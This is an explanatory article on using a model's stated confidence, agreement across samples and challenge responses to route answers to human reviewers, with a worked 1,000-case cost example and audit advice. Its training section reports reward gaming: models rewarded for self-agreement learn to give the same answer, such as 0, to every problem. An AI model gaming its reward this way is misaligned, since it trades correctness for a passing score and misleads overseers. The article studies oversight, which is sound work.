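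Stated confidence can be a much better signal at the end of a task than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on research tasks that required searching the web. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agent later abandoned. Llama's AUROC of 0.29 in the household tasks doesn't contradict this, because Lin and colleagues pooled readings from every step and used a much smaller model.

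For two of the models, Li and colleagues also compared the final confidence of one run with agreement across eight runs, measured by semantic entropy. Confidence predicted failure better on both sets of web-browsing questions, while semantic entropy predicted it better on a set of expert-level exam questions.

Flagging runs with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Halfway through, the same threshold flagged nearly every run, and the share of flagged runs that failed was barely above the overall failure rate of 62%. Restarting after a low final confidence also gave better results than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps. In command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, confidence at the halfway point was more useful, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78.

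Interrupting an agent unnecessarily can damage its work as well as waste the reviewer's time. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) combined 14 uncertainty measures to detect failed runs of agents that operate apps, with AUROCs of up to 0.73. Intervening at a random step of a run that would have succeeded lowered its score by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another.

A research agent that only reads should usually wait until the end of the task to decide whether to call a human. An agent that sends payments or deletes files has to decide before it acts. When a mistake would do serious harm, even a small chance of error justifies a check, so a stated confidence of 85% or even 95% is not enough to skip it.

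### A staged policy on 1,000 cases

A system can start with the signal that takes the least computation and use the others only for cases the first leaves unresolved. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) takes this approach with a small model, then a large one, then a human expert. The example here applies it to the three signals, with illustrative numbers.

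Suppose a model answers 800 ordinary cases, where an error costs $20, and 200 costly ones, where an error costs $80. It gets 12% of each group wrong. A human review costs $4 and always finds the right answer, so escalating a case lowers the expected cost when the chance of error is above 20% for an ordinary case or 5% for a costly one.

The system first escalates answers with low stated confidence. It then draws a second sample for the rest and escalates those where the two answers differ. Finally, it challenges the remaining answers only in high-stakes cases and escalates those that change.

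| Stage | Cases checked | Sent to a person | Wrong among those sent | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Second sample | 900 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Challenge, costly cases | 156 | 12 | 4 | 36 |

Before the challenge, about 5.1% of the remaining answers are wrong in both ordinary and costly cases. This rate is far below the review threshold for ordinary cases, so the system gives those answers. It is just above the threshold for costly cases, where reviewing all 156 answers would cost $624 and prevent $640 of errors. When challenged on these 156, the model changes 12 answers, a third of which were wrong, and keeps 144, of which 2.8% are wrong. Reviewing only the 12 that changed costs $48 and leaves $320 of errors.

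In total, people review 232 cases and the system answers the other 768, getting 36 (4.7%) wrong. The reviews cost $928 and the remaining errors cost $960, which comes to $1,888. The extra model calls would add about $92 at the prices used in the previous section. Without the signals, the best policy would be to review every costly case and no ordinary ones, which would cost $2,720.

If reviewers had time for only 150 cases, they should take the 56 flagged high-stakes cases first, then the 80 ordinary cases with low stated confidence, and finally 14 of the 96 ordinary cases where the samples differ.

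The challenge is the stage least certain to help. The example assumes that it makes the model change half of its wrong answers and about 5% of its right ones, even though these answers all have high confidence and two matching samples already. No study has measured those rates for such answers. If the model changed right and wrong answers equally often, the developer could drop the stage.

### Errors that pass every check

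In all 36 remaining errors, the model stated high confidence and its samples agreed. In the 4 that occurred in high-stakes cases, it also kept its answer when challenged. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the share of cases that are wrong but pass a screening step as $\pi(1-d)$, where $\pi$ is the overall error rate and $d$ is the share of errors that the step detects. Here that is 0.12 × (1 − 0.70), or 3.6% of all cases.

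More samples of the same kind may not help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most hard science problems. Two tests meant to identify these problems from only a few samples did not prevent the losses in accuracy.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't tell how many errors go unflagged. If a model update doubled the number of confident, repeated errors from 36 to 72, the reviewers' queue could look the same. The system therefore also needs to send them a random sample of the answers it would otherwise trust. A sample of 50 is too small here, because there is about an 8% chance that it contains no errors. If an audit of 200 found 9 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 8%.

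Random audits also provide labelled cases for setting new thresholds. Flagged cases alone are unsuitable because they have a far higher error rate than ordinary traffic and include none of the errors the system missed. Planting errors can help estimate the detection rate, but *Jev-LiteMAS* points out that the proportion of planted errors does not show how common real ones are.

An audit measures how many errors get past the system's checks, but it catches only those in its sample. To catch the others, a system needs evidence that doesn't come from the same model, such as a database lookup, a calculation run as code or a source document. A second model can also help, but less than it appears to if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

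### How training can weaken the signals

A signal may stop working once developers train a model to score well on it. Even ordinary training can make stated confidence less reliable because, according to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, reward models often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right.

Rewarding only correct answers can also make stated confidence useless. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using questions that require combining facts. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, no better than chance. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% every time. When the reward also penalized miscalibrated confidence, the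 AUROC rose to 0.69 and the ECE fell to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%). On other kinds of question, the model trained with the penalty had an AUROC of 0.68 but an ECE of 0.21, so a new subject would still need its own threshold.

Agreement across samples fails more severely when it becomes the training reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for matching the majority of its own 32 answers. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with an answer key. After 400 to 600 training steps on one dataset, accuracy began to collapse while agreement jumped, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated the mass of sugar for a solution but gave 0 as its final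 answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's samples agreed.

Training on majority votes can also do less visible damage. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), it raised agreement much faster than training on correct answers did, without a matching gain in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Developers could use the same problems to check whether agreement still predicts correctness.

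Training a model to resist pushback can make it less willing to correct itself. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep right answers when a user objected. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's cave rate fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown real evidence fell by 49 to 54 points. This trade-off did not appear on questions about lesser-known people and works, where the same training cut the cave rate by 42 points and raised corrections by about 10. Training the models both to resist pushback and to correct errors reduced the trade-off in three of the four but did not remove it.

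Deferring to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources may partly depend on the same parts of a model. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users in open models, the models also became less responsive to such corrections.

These experiments measure corrections after real evidence, which a bare challenge doesn't provide, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a flipped answer is likely to have been wrong. But if training made the model in the staged example keep every answer when challenged, the model would look less sycophantic, and the system would release all 8 wrong answers that reached the last stage.
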